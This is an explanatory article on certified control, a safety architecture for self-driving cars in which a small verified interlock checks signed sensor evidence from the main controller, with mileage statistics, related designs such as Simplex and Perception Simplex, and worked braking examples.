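# Certified control: a safety architecture for self-driving cars in which a small interlock checks the main controller's evidence

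## Self-driving safety, trusted components and interlocks

Certified control is a safety architecture for self-driving cars. In most designs, large programs interpret the sensor data, plan the driving and command the brakes and steering, and a fault in any of them can cause a crash. Under certified control, this software, called the main controller, must submit a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate is a selection of sensor readings that serve as evidence that the action is safe. A much smaller component, the interlock, checks the certificate and lets the action through to the car if the check succeeds. Otherwise, it substitutes a safer action, usually braking. Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute proposed the scheme in *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (2019).

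*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes how safe a car is from how much confidence anyone can justifiably have in its safety. A car might be very safe without anyone being able to know it. The design is meant to provide both safety and justified confidence, but most of its unusual features come from the second aim.

### What road mileage can show

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, examined whether it is practical to learn how safe a self-driving car is by driving it and counting the crashes. This is difficult because road deaths, though numerous, are rare per mile. In 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, and Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

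Let *F* be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and *R* = 1 − *F* the probability of completing the mile without one. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of *n* clean miles in a row is *R*ⁿ. Now suppose that a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true failure rate were *F* or worse, a record this clean would come about with a probability of at most *R*ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *F*, the fleet has to drive far enough to bring that probability down to 1 − *C*:

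*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0. For a very small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so the formula reduces to *n* ≈ 3.0 / *F*. With the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, *n* is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a hundred cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

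That distance assumes nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% takes far more driving. It requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are much more frequent, so estimating their rates takes fewer miles.

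| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any failure, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

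When Jackson and colleagues made this argument in 2021, they compared the 275 million miles with the 20 million then claimed by Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The record on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the data behind them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It used the written accounts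 of crashes that companies must file with the federal government, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

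Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet with the same death rate would have slightly more than a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death, so even 271 million miles with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million that 95% confidence requires.

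What counts as a failure is also less clear than the formula suggests. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so they would count a death of this kind, though a tally of deaths that the self-driving car caused would presumably leave it out. The choice matters because many of the 78 driverless Waymo crashes reviewed in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The review covered crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that had injured someone or set off an airbag.

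The formula also assumes the same *R* for every mile, but changing the software changes *R*, and more mileage does not solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues, who credit the observation to Ben Sherman, conclude that the statistical evidence lapses as soon as the code changes. Read strictly, this means that the mileage count restarts at zero with every update, which seems too severe for a small repair. Some of the old evidence surely still applies, but how much depends on what the engineers changed and what else it could affect, which cannot be determined from the mileage. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, reasoning that dividing them would leave too little data in each part. It also notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

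### Safety cases and the cost of proof

Waymo evaluates each candidate software release against acceptance criteria before releasing it, rather than basing the decision on mileage. It then uses the road record to confirm that the evaluation was sound. A safety case presents such a judgement formally, as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment.

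Other branches of engineering have long worked this way. Each skyscraper has a unique design, and engineers argue that it will stand by calculating its stability under the forces they expect, rather than by building and testing several copies. In Britain, a government standard requires safety cases for critical systems such as nuclear power plants. Jackson and colleagues concede that the method lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, since it is judged by whether the argument convinces experts. But a safety case can draw on the structure of the design, whereas a road test ignores the car's internal workings and covers most of its miles in the situations least likely to reveal anything.

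The safety argument for a car combines several claims, which together have to imply the safety requirement. One claim might be that the braking software meets its specification, another that the brakes deliver a certain deceleration on a wet road, and another that the distance sensor does not report empty space where there is a wall. Each claim needs its own justification. Claims about physical components require measurement and expert inspection. Software allows a stronger justification, formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Testing can only sample the inputs, and a large program has so many possible states that the sample is always a tiny fraction.

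The main obstacle to full verification is cost. Even without proofs, very careful software is expensive. NASA's flight software has cost over $1,000 per line, against $10 to $50 for conventional code. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, a fully verified microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Verifying its roughly 10,000 lines of code required about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work, or one person-year for every 400 lines of code at most.

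The software of a self-driving car is much larger than seL4, but size is perhaps a smaller obstacle to proving it correct than the lack of a precise specification. Kernel developers can write down what a kernel should do, but nobody has a precise statement of which camera images should count as containing a pedestrian. Engineers use machine learning to detect pedestrians because they lack such a statement, and without one they cannot prove that the neural network is correct.

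### Trusted bases

If it isn't feasible to prove a whole system correct, engineers can try to design it so that safety depends on only a small part, called the trusted base. The trusted base consists of the components that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. Any other component can fail without making the claim false. "Trusted" here means only that safety depends on a component, not that the component is reliable. A poorly made component is therefore part of the trusted base if safety depends on it, though the designer would like to remove that dependence.

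Encrypted messaging is the standard example. A message passes through many machines that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. If the programs that encrypt and decrypt it are correct, those machines cannot read the message or alter it undetected, though they can still lose it. The trusted base for secrecy and integrity therefore excludes the whole network between the sender and the recipient.

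A designer who places a component outside the trusted base must justify this in the safety case. The safety case must show that the components inside the base are enough on their own to secure the property, and that nothing outside can interfere with them, for instance by overwriting their memory. If something outside can interfere, a proof that the small component is correct gives little assurance.

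### Interlocks, the Boeing 777 and Simplex

An interlock is a device that prevents a machine from doing something dangerous, regardless of what the rest of the machine does. For example, a microwave oven has a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door. The switch plays no part in cooking, but because it can override the rest of the oven, only the switch has to work correctly to keep the oven from running with the door open.

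In more demanding systems, the interlock can be a complete second controller. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight controller gives highly optimised behaviour over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older and simpler 747, runs alongside it and keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The safety argument can then rely on the simpler controller and the mechanism that lets it override the main one.

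The Simplex architecture puts this idea in a general form. It has a high-performance controller, which may be as intricate as the designers like and may include neural networks, and a high-assurance controller, which they build conservatively and with great care. Both run all the time. The designers define two sets of states:

- The *safe region* contains the states that respect the system's operating limits and in which nothing bad, such as a collision, has happened.
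- The *recovery region* is a smaller set inside it. From any state in the recovery region, the high-assurance controller can take over and keep the system within the safe region from then on.

The high-performance controller stays in command while the system is inside the recovery region. At the boundary, control switches to the high-assurance controller.

A car approaching a stationary lorry shows why the inner recovery region is necessary. Suppose the state is the car's speed and its distance to the lorry, and the high-assurance controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres away at that speed, it is still in the safe region because it has hit nothing, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the switch happened at the edge of the safe region, the car would already be hitting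 the lorry. The recovery region consists of the states in which the distance is at least the stopping distance, so at this speed the switch has to happen at 40 metres, or slightly earlier to allow for delay in the electronics.

Faults in the high-performance controller no longer make the car unsafe. Even if it accelerates towards the lorry, it loses command at a distance that is at least 40 metres and grows with speed. Safety still depends on working brakes, a correct braking program and switching rule, and accurate figures for distance and speed.

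The last of these conditions is the hard one in a self-driving car. Speed is easy to measure, but the distance to the nearest obstacle is computed by software that interprets camera images or laser reflections. Simplex takes that software's output as given, which makes the software part of the trusted base. An interlock with its own perception software has similar difficulties. Certified control keeps the interlock's veto but leaves the interpretation to the main controller, which must support its conclusion with evidence that a simple program can check.

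### Origin of certified control

The idea became public in the summer of 2019. MIT and the Toyota Research Institute filed a provisional patent application on 9 July, and the workshop paper followed within days, at a meeting attached to that year's conference on Computer Aided Verification. Daniel Jackson of MIT was the first author, and Jonathan DeCastro and Soonho Kong were the two from Toyota. *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, the project page at MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a joint project with the institute that Toyota partly funded.

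The full patent application, *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2021), dates from 26 November 2019, and the US patent office published it on 14 January 2021. Its inventors are the workshop paper's authors, with Nikos Arechiga added and Armando Solar-Lezama left out. A draft paper and several theses followed in 2020. From then on the group usually wrote "monitor" instead of "interlock", the term used in the workshop paper and the patent application.

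The March 2021 paper has nine authors, from MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. By then the group had run certificates for laser and camera data on a one-tenth-scale model racecar and had formally verified the program that checks the laser certificate.

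## Why an interlock that interprets the sensors itself is hard to verify

Simplex leaves the car's perception software, which interprets the sensor readings, in the trusted base. Adding a second set of sensors does not change this, because the same software interprets their readings. Jackson and colleagues argue that perception in a self-driving car is more complicated and more prone to error than control, so Simplex guards against the less likely fault.

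The crash record fits this view. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which official investigation reports exist. Three of the cars failed to detect something large in their path: a truck, a semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushioned roadside barrier). In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Four crashes are a small sample, and these descriptions do not settle what caused each one.

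Proving the perception software correct would solve the problem, but its neural networks lack a precise specification, and even with one, they would be too large for today's proof tools. A common building block, the ReLU, passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a proof tool has to consider two cases for each ReLU. A network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and a vision network can have millions of ReLUs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) still describes verification as impractical for the networks in self-driving cars.

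Another option is to give the interlock its own perception software, much simpler than the main system's. Jackson and colleagues found this attractive at first, but decided it would not work.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

In certified control, an interlock is judged by three properties. It is *verifiable* if it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. Otherwise it is a second unproven program, which adds less confidence than engineers often assume. It is *tolerant* if it intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk. An interlock that triggers emergency braking on an empty motorway is not tolerant. Handing control to a human driver instead is also a problem, because people's attention lapses when they have nothing to do. An interlock is *sensitive* if it prevents harm across a wide range of typical conditions, which includes avoiding a collision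 when it can rather than only softening it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that an interlock that interprets the sensors itself can have at most two of three properties, which are being verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable interlock can easily be sensitive, by never letting the car move, or tolerant, by never intervening. To be both tolerant and sensitive, it has to tell real obstacles from harmless readings in nearly all conditions, and they argue that this takes perception software too complex to verify.

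That last step is a judgement about how complex the software has to be, and Jackson and colleagues do not prove it. A proof would need more precise definitions, since "a wide range of typical conditions" has no exact boundary. In the 2020 draft, which uses "honest" for tolerant and "sound" for sensitive, they claimed that the conventional design fails to satisfy all three properties. In 2021 they said only that it was unlikely to satisfy all three.

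### The snow example

The paper's example is an interlock that uses LiDAR to look for obstacles in falling snow. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a set of points in space. Some pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. An interlock without a snow filter could brake when the share of points nearer than some critical distance reaches a fixed threshold.

The 2021 paper considers thresholds of 10% and 90%. It claims that the low one would miss a motorcycle covering less than 10% of the points, and that the high one would make the car brake for snow on an empty road. If the threshold is the share of near points that triggers the brakes, the second claim cannot be right, because raising the threshold can only make the car brake less often. Both claims make sense if the percentages are the share of points that must be clear before the car may proceed, which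 may be the intended meaning. The 2020 draft has the same passage.

A recalculation shows that the conflict is real. It uses a critical distance of 40 metres, the stopping distance in the earlier lorry example, and counts only the points that cover the car's lane, a rectangle 3.6 metres wide and 2 metres high at that distance. A motorcycle and rider, about 0.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, block 1.2 of the 7.2 square metres, or 17% of evenly spread points. A small child, 0.4 metres by 1 metre, blocks 6%. If heavy snow sent back 20% of the pulses early, a figure chosen only for illustration, a motorcycle in that snow would bring the share of early returns to 20% plus 17% of the remaining 80%, or 33%.

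| Lane ahead | Near points | Threshold 10% | Threshold 25% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, heavy snow | 20% | Brakes needlessly | Drives on | Drives on |
| Child, clear air | 6% | Misses the child | Misses the child | Misses the child |
| Motorcycle, clear air | 17% | Brakes | Misses the motorcycle | Misses the motorcycle |
| Motorcycle, heavy snow | 33% | Brakes | Brakes | Misses the motorcycle |

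With a 10% threshold, the interlock brakes for snow and still misses the child. Raising the threshold to 25% removes the false alarm, but then the interlock misses the motorcycle on a clear day. In general, let *s* be the largest share of near points that snow can produce, and *m* the share that the smallest dangerous obstacle covers. A fixed threshold *T* has to satisfy *s* < *T* ≤ *m*, which is impossible if *s* ≥ *m*.

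Counting points across the whole scan, as the paper's wording suggests, works even less well. Bansal and colleagues describe a roof LiDAR used in Waymo's public dataset. It has 64 beams, sits 2.184 metres above the road, and covers angles from 2.4 degrees above the horizontal to 17.6 degrees below it. One rotation yields about 169,000 points. If the beams are evenly spaced, a motorcycle at 40 metres accounts for fewer than 60 points, or 0.03%, while about 72% of the beams hit the road within 40 metres even when the road is empty.

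This rules out a fixed share, but an interlock could use another simple rule, such as looking for patches of neighbouring points at similar distances. A solid obstacle returns such patches, whereas snowflakes return scattered points. That rule would be a snow filter, and the designer would have to show that a filter good enough for driving is still small enough to verify. Certified control avoids this problem by leaving the filtering to the main controller.

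### Automatic emergency braking and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An interlock that lacks one of the properties can still be useful. Many cars now have automatic emergency braking, and Jackson and colleagues describe a version that uses radar. It brakes only when the vehicle in front is so close that braking is essential, which helps to avoid false alarms. But the car may then brake too late to prevent a collision, so Jackson and colleagues do not count the system as sensitive.

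In 2024 the US road safety agency NHTSA adopted a stricter standard that would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to pass tests for false braking. These requirements test sensitivity and tolerance on a track. The standard does not require a proof about the software, so a carmaker can meet it with neural networks that nobody can verify.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formal rules about how much room a car must leave other road users. The rules are simple enough to analyse, but they apply to positions that the car's full perception system computes. This allows the scheme to be both tolerant and sensitive, although it also keeps the whole perception system in the trusted base.

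### A simple detector with known limits

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois, who originated Simplex, has worked with Ayoosh Bansal, Marco Caccamo and others on the kind of interlock that Jackson and colleagues rejected. They began by reducing what the interlock has to detect. To avoid a collision, it must determine how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks, but not what the obstacle is. A path is safe if it stays out of the combined area of all obstacles, and the interlock can determine that area without distinguishing the obstacles from one another. This avoids much of the specification problem, because "something at least this tall at this distance" has a precise meaning, unlike "a pedestrian".

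Their detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which goes through the LiDAR points one vertical column at a time, from the lowest beam up. For each pair of successive points, it computes the angle between the horizontal and the line joining them. The angle is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If it changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks the point as an obstacle, along with every point above it in the column.

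Bansal and colleagues proved when this method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. If two successive beams hit an upright obstacle, the line from the last road point to the first obstacle point has an angle *α*, and the line between the two obstacle points has an angle of 90°. The angle changes first by *α* and then by 90° − *α*, so one of the changes is at least 45°, far above the 10° threshold, and the algorithm detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits, the algorithm detects the obstacle only if *α* itself exceeds 10°. Because the beams spread out with distance, a more distant obstacle must be taller to guarantee detection. The group approximates this requirement with the linear condition *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *y* is the obstacle's height and *x* its distance.

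The guarantee has conditions:

- Every beam must return from the first solid object it meets, which can fail in dust, smoke, fog or rain.
- The obstacle must be too wide to fit between neighbouring beams, which means just under 18 centimetres at 75 metres for the Waymo sensor.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the roof sensor alone cannot cover anything closer than 6.7 metres.

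The proof also covers only the step that separates road from obstacles, not the later steps that group the points and remove false alarms.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. These contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were beyond the minimum distance and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found that the detector had correctly detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and judged that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the dataset's label was too large or misplaced, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

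The detector had no misses in 7,565 trials, but the trials are not independent, since the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. If they were, the formula used earlier for road mileage would put the true miss rate below about 0.04%, at 95% confidence. The result also relies on the researchers' own review of the doubtful cases. It is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, but weaker than the number of trials suggests.

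### Perception Simplex

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues turned this detector into an interlock for Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The interlock compares the obstacles it detects with those Apollo detects, and brakes if Apollo has missed one that the car could hit within its stopping time. It guards only against missed obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road, the interlock brakes only until Apollo detects the deer, even if Apollo then hits it. The reasoning is that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other cars, and the interlock cannot judge this.

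The detection limits determine how fast the car may drive. If the interlock takes a time *L* to respond and the car then brakes at a deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* covers *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Setting this equal to the available stopping distance *D* and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

For the back of a saloon car, with *a* = 7.5 metres per second squared and *L* = 0.01 seconds, the group calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, about 64 kilometres per hour. These figures imply that *D* is about 21 metres. The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, but beyond *D* its beams are too widely spaced to guarantee detection.

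The value of *L* looks too low. The formula requires the worst-case delay, but the longest times the group measured for the interlock's two stages add up to 48 milliseconds. Using that figure lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

The group tested the interlock in 2,400 simulated runs, with a stationary vehicle in the car's path, starting distances of 10 to 100 metres and speeds of 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, they made Apollo's obstacle detection fail. In another third, the car braked from the first moment, which is the best any interlock could do. Below the calculated speed limit, these two sets of runs had identical outcomes, including crashes when the car started too close to stop. Above the limit, the interlock had more collisions than immediate braking.

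In principle, the design handles fog by lowering the speed limit. The group estimates that dense fog cuts LiDAR range by a factor of 100, which would be to one metre for the simulated sensor. The formula then gives a limit of about 3.6 metres per second, a jogging pace. The car remains protected if it obeys this limit, but few passengers would accept such a low speed.

### The cost in unnecessary braking

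Excessive caution can mean low speed limits or worst-case assumptions about the vehicle's own abilities. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the design to air taxis in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*. They replaced the fixed worst-case deceleration with a value that the control software keeps updating, so the aircraft can descend faster when conditions allow.

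The *Synergistic Simplex* paper of 2026 concedes that Perception Simplex can seriously reduce a car's performance even when the main software has no fault. In one simulated test, the main software failed to detect an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own lane but not blocking it. Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, and it completed only one of ten runs and ended the other nine by braking to a stop.

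The researchers then gave the interlock the lane positions from the main system's neural network. It still braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, but for those in the next lane it only released the accelerator. With this version, the car completed seven of the ten runs. In another test, with an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the main software alone and never with either interlock. All these tests used stationary obstacles in clear daylight, with no other traffic.

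The gain in tolerance makes the interlock dependent on a neural network. Bansal and colleagues prove that if the lane positions are correct, failing to detect an obstacle cannot cause a crash on its own. They consider this assumption acceptable because a car with wrong lane positions is in danger anyway, just as one with broken brakes would be. But if lane and obstacle detection fail together, the interlock may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake for it, so the new design then offers less protection than the old one. The paper treats the two functions as independent, but in the test both came from one end-to-end network, so a shared fault seems quite possible. This version gives up some verifiability to become more tolerant, much as Jackson and colleagues would have predicted.

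A second change avoids this trade-off by having the interlock report the missed obstacle to the planner before braking, then check the planner's new path. In a separate simulation with this change, the car reached its destination in 29 of 39 runs. The method adds no neural network to the trusted base, but it helps only if the planner reacts before the car has to brake.

The claim that there is a three-way conflict is therefore an engineering judgement, and this work has weakened the case for it. For stationary obstacles in clear weather, at moderate speeds, a conventional interlock can have an analysable detector and reliably prevent collisions, and better cooperation with the planner can reduce its unnecessary stops. The original claim covers a much wider range of conditions, where it still looks plausible. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem, and their detector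 has not been proven to handle snow. A snowflake near the car can produce the same sudden change of angle as a solid obstacle, and the proof does not cover the steps that might filter it out.

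## What the controller and the interlock do in each control cycle

Driving software works in cycles. Many times a second, it takes in new sensor readings, works out what is around the car and decides what to do next. Certified control adds a check before each decision takes effect.

### From the sensors to the brakes

In the 2019 design by Jackson and colleagues, one cycle has five steps:

1. The sensors take their readings and send them to the main controller. Each reading carries the time and a digital signature, which is a code that exposes any later change to the reading.
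2. The main controller interprets the readings and chooses an action, which may simply be to carry on as before.
3. The main controller selects readings that show the action to be safe. It sends them to the interlock with the action, and this package is the certificate.
4. The interlock checks that the readings come from the car's own sensors, that they are recent, that they support the controller's interpretation and that they make the action safe.
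5. If all the checks succeed, the interlock passes the action to the low-level controller, which converts it into commands for the throttle, brakes and steering. If any check fails, the interlock sends a replacement action, usually braking.

The sensor readings therefore reach the interlock through the untrusted main controller. This is acceptable because the readings are signed, so the main controller can choose which ones to forward but cannot alter or invent any. In 2021, Jackson and colleagues also suggested giving the interlock its own sensor. The certificate would then contain only coordinates, and the interlock would look up the distances at those points without interpreting the rest of the scan.

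A certificate always contains the proposed action and some signed sensor data. It can also contain the controller's interpretation of the data, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the position of the lane lines. This makes the check easier, since the interlock only has to test the interpretation against the sensor data.

The main controller sends the interlock one certificate per cycle, and the interlock sends no queries back. In *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from the MIT project, Richmond (2020) considered letting the interlock query the controller about suspicious regions of a LiDAR scan, but the exchange would have taken extra time and had no obvious advantage.

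The interlock also stops the car if a certificate is missing. In the MIT group's prototype for camera images, it does so after 0.8 seconds without one, so the car cannot keep driving unsupervised if the main controller crashes. At 20 metres per second, this delay would add 16 metres to a full-size car's stopping distance.

The interlock checks each certificate independently of earlier ones. Jackson and colleagues thought some latitude might be desirable, such as letting the interlock use recently accepted certificates when a check fails, but in general they took a failed check to mean that the main controller is broken and the car is "driving blind". They later proposed combining evidence from several cycles so that the interlock would not reject a certificate because a passing vehicle briefly hid a lane line.

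### Speeding up behind another car

The 2019 paper illustrates the check with a car travelling at 10 metres per second on a straight highway. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its main controller has found only one obstacle, another car 100 metres ahead, and proposes speeding up to 20 metres per second.

Whether this is safe depends on the stopping distance. A car that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and its average speed during that time is *v*/2. It therefore covers a distance of

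*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

This gives 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres at the current speed and, as in the earlier lorry example, 40 metres at the proposed one. Since 40 metres is well under 100, the car could stop in time even if the car ahead stopped instantly. Jackson and colleagues specify in the patent application that the car ahead is moving in the same direction, which matters because an instant stop would not be the worst case for an oncoming car.

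The certificate has four parts:

- the current speed, signed by a unit that calculates it only from the rotation of the wheels
- a small number of LiDAR points on the outline of the car ahead, signed by the LiDAR
- the claimed distance to that car, 100 metres
- the proposed action, which is to speed up to 20 metres per second

The interlock first verifies the signatures and timestamps on the speed and the LiDAR points. It then checks that no LiDAR point in the certificate is closer than the claimed distance. Finally, it compares the stopping distance at the proposed speed with the claimed distance. All three checks succeed, so it passes the action on.

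If one of the LiDAR points is only 35 metres away, the outcome depends on what the main controller claims and proposes. The last row of the table assumes the 0.8-second age limit that the group later used for camera images.

| Nearest LiDAR point | Claimed distance | Proposed speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 100 m | 20 m/s | Accepted, because the car can stop in 40 m |
| 35 m | 100 m | 20 m/s | Rejected, because the claim exceeds a reading |
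| 35 m | 35 m | 20 m/s | Rejected, because stopping takes 40 m |
| 35 m | 35 m | 10 m/s | Accepted, because the car can stop in 10 m |
| 100 m, measured 2 seconds ago | 100 m | 20 m/s | Rejected, because the reading is too old |

An accepted certificate covers only the current cycle. For example, if the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 75 metres before reaching 20 metres per second. If the car ahead had stopped instantly at the start, only 25 metres would then remain, which is too short a distance to stop in.

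The checks in later cycles prevent this. Once the gap falls below 40 metres, the interlock rejects any certificate that proposes 20 metres per second. At that point the car has reached about 18.4 metres per second and can stop in 34 metres, leaving a margin of 6 metres. A delay of just under a quarter of a second between the reading and the braking would use up this margin, and a car already travelling at a steady 20 metres per second would have no margin. A practical check would have to allow for this delay, as Perception Simplex does.

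### What belongs to the trusted base

The trusted base has four kinds of component. It excludes everything in the main controller, including the software that interprets and combines sensor data, plans the driving and generates the certificates.

| Component | In the trusted base? | Possible result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes | A false reading carries a valid signature |
| Interlock | Yes | An unsafe action passes the check |
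| Low-level controller | Yes | A command to brake produces too little braking |
| Actuators, such as the brakes | Yes | The car takes longer to stop than the check assumed |
| Main controller | No | The certificate fails and the car brakes |

Jackson and colleagues say the low-level controller, which is also software, would benefit from verification. The unit that calculates the speed must be in the trusted base too, because the interlock accepts its figure without further evidence. The same applies to other signed sources. To show that the lane continues far enough ahead, Jackson and colleagues suggest adding signed map segments and a signed GPS position to the certificate. But a signature on a map proves only where the map came from, so safety would also depend on the map matching the road.

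The replacement action can also enlarge the trusted base. *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR* describes an interlock that always responds by signalling the actuators to brake, while the patent application also allows it to use the throttle or steering. Because braking can be dangerous, the 2019 design has an optional direct link from the sensors to the interlock, which may be used only to check that the intervention is safe. Any software that interprets the data from this link would join the trusted base, so an elaborate check could bring back the complexity that certified control is meant to remove.

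### What a successful check guarantees

The safety claim for a single cycle can be stated as a rule:

*For every action and every certificate, if check(action, certificate) succeeds and the trusted base works, the action is safe.*

The rule doesn't depend on how the main controller produced the certificate. It must hold whether the controller is working, faulty or under an attacker's control, so the controller can stay outside the trusted base.

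At design time, engineers have to decide what a certificate must contain, write the exact conditions for accepting it, and argue that any certificate meeting those conditions implies that the action is safe. They also specify values such as the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. While the car is driving, the interlock only tests whether the current certificate meets the conditions. If it does, the engineers' general argument and the evidence in the certificate together make a safety case for that one action.

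The guarantee therefore depends on design-time assumptions. If ice reduced the car's deceleration from 5 to 1.5 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second would take 133 metres, but the interlock would still accept the proposal to speed up with 100 metres clear. Jackson and colleagues list slippery roads among the hazards that a certificate might not cover, along with boulders rolling down a hillside and a road that has collapsed in an earthquake. In 2021 they expected that a controller in conditions its designers had not considered would probably fail to produce a valid certificate, so the car would stop. That seems right for conditions that degrade the sensor evidence, such as dense fog, but ice can leave the LiDAR points looking normal.

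A check is *sound*, in the logician's sense rather than the 2020 draft's, if it never passes an unsafe action. The check in the 2019 example is not fully sound, even on a dry road. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 35 metres ahead, and the main controller submits only LiDAR points on the car 100 metres away. Every condition in the example holds, because a LiDAR point shows only that the line from the sensor to that point is clear. Jackson and colleagues noted that the points cover only "certain trajectories", and suggested requiring more points to make misleading certificates harder to produce.

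The later LiDAR certificate fixes this problem by requiring points across the whole lane. Richmond tests the idea on a mailbox 1 metre tall and 0.25 metres wide, 10 metres ahead of a car moving too fast to stop in time. If the main controller includes any points on the mailbox, they are too close and the interlock rejects the certificate. If it leaves them all out, the remaining points either fail to span the lane or have a gap where the mailbox is, and the interlock still rejects the certificate, provided the largest gap it allows is narrower than the mailbox.

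Soundness alone does not make a car usable, since an interlock that rejects every certificate is sound. The main controller must also be able to certify the safe actions that ordinary driving requires. According to MIT CSAIL's project page, the interlock endorses the main controller's commands when the controller works and rejects them when it fails. Soundness does not guarantee either behavior, because a faulty controller may still propose a safe action with good evidence, and a working controller may have too few sensor points to prove that the road is clear even when it is.

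A bug can also make the main controller choose poor evidence for a safe action, and the car then brakes unnecessarily. Jackson and colleagues call this a significant difference from a conventional interlock, which examines the road for itself. They consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but concede that this is more problematic when stopping is risky. This qualifies their claim that certified control can be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once, because its tolerance depends partly on the unverified main controller.

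### Why sanity checks are weaker

Many programs check themselves while they run. A sanity check, often written as a runtime assertion, tests whether a value in the program is plausible. In a car, it might test that the planned path has no impossibly sharp turns or that a detected vehicle has not jumped 50 metres between two camera frames. A related method, the reasonableness monitor, compares the perception software's output with common-sense rules and would flag a report of a mailbox crossing the street.

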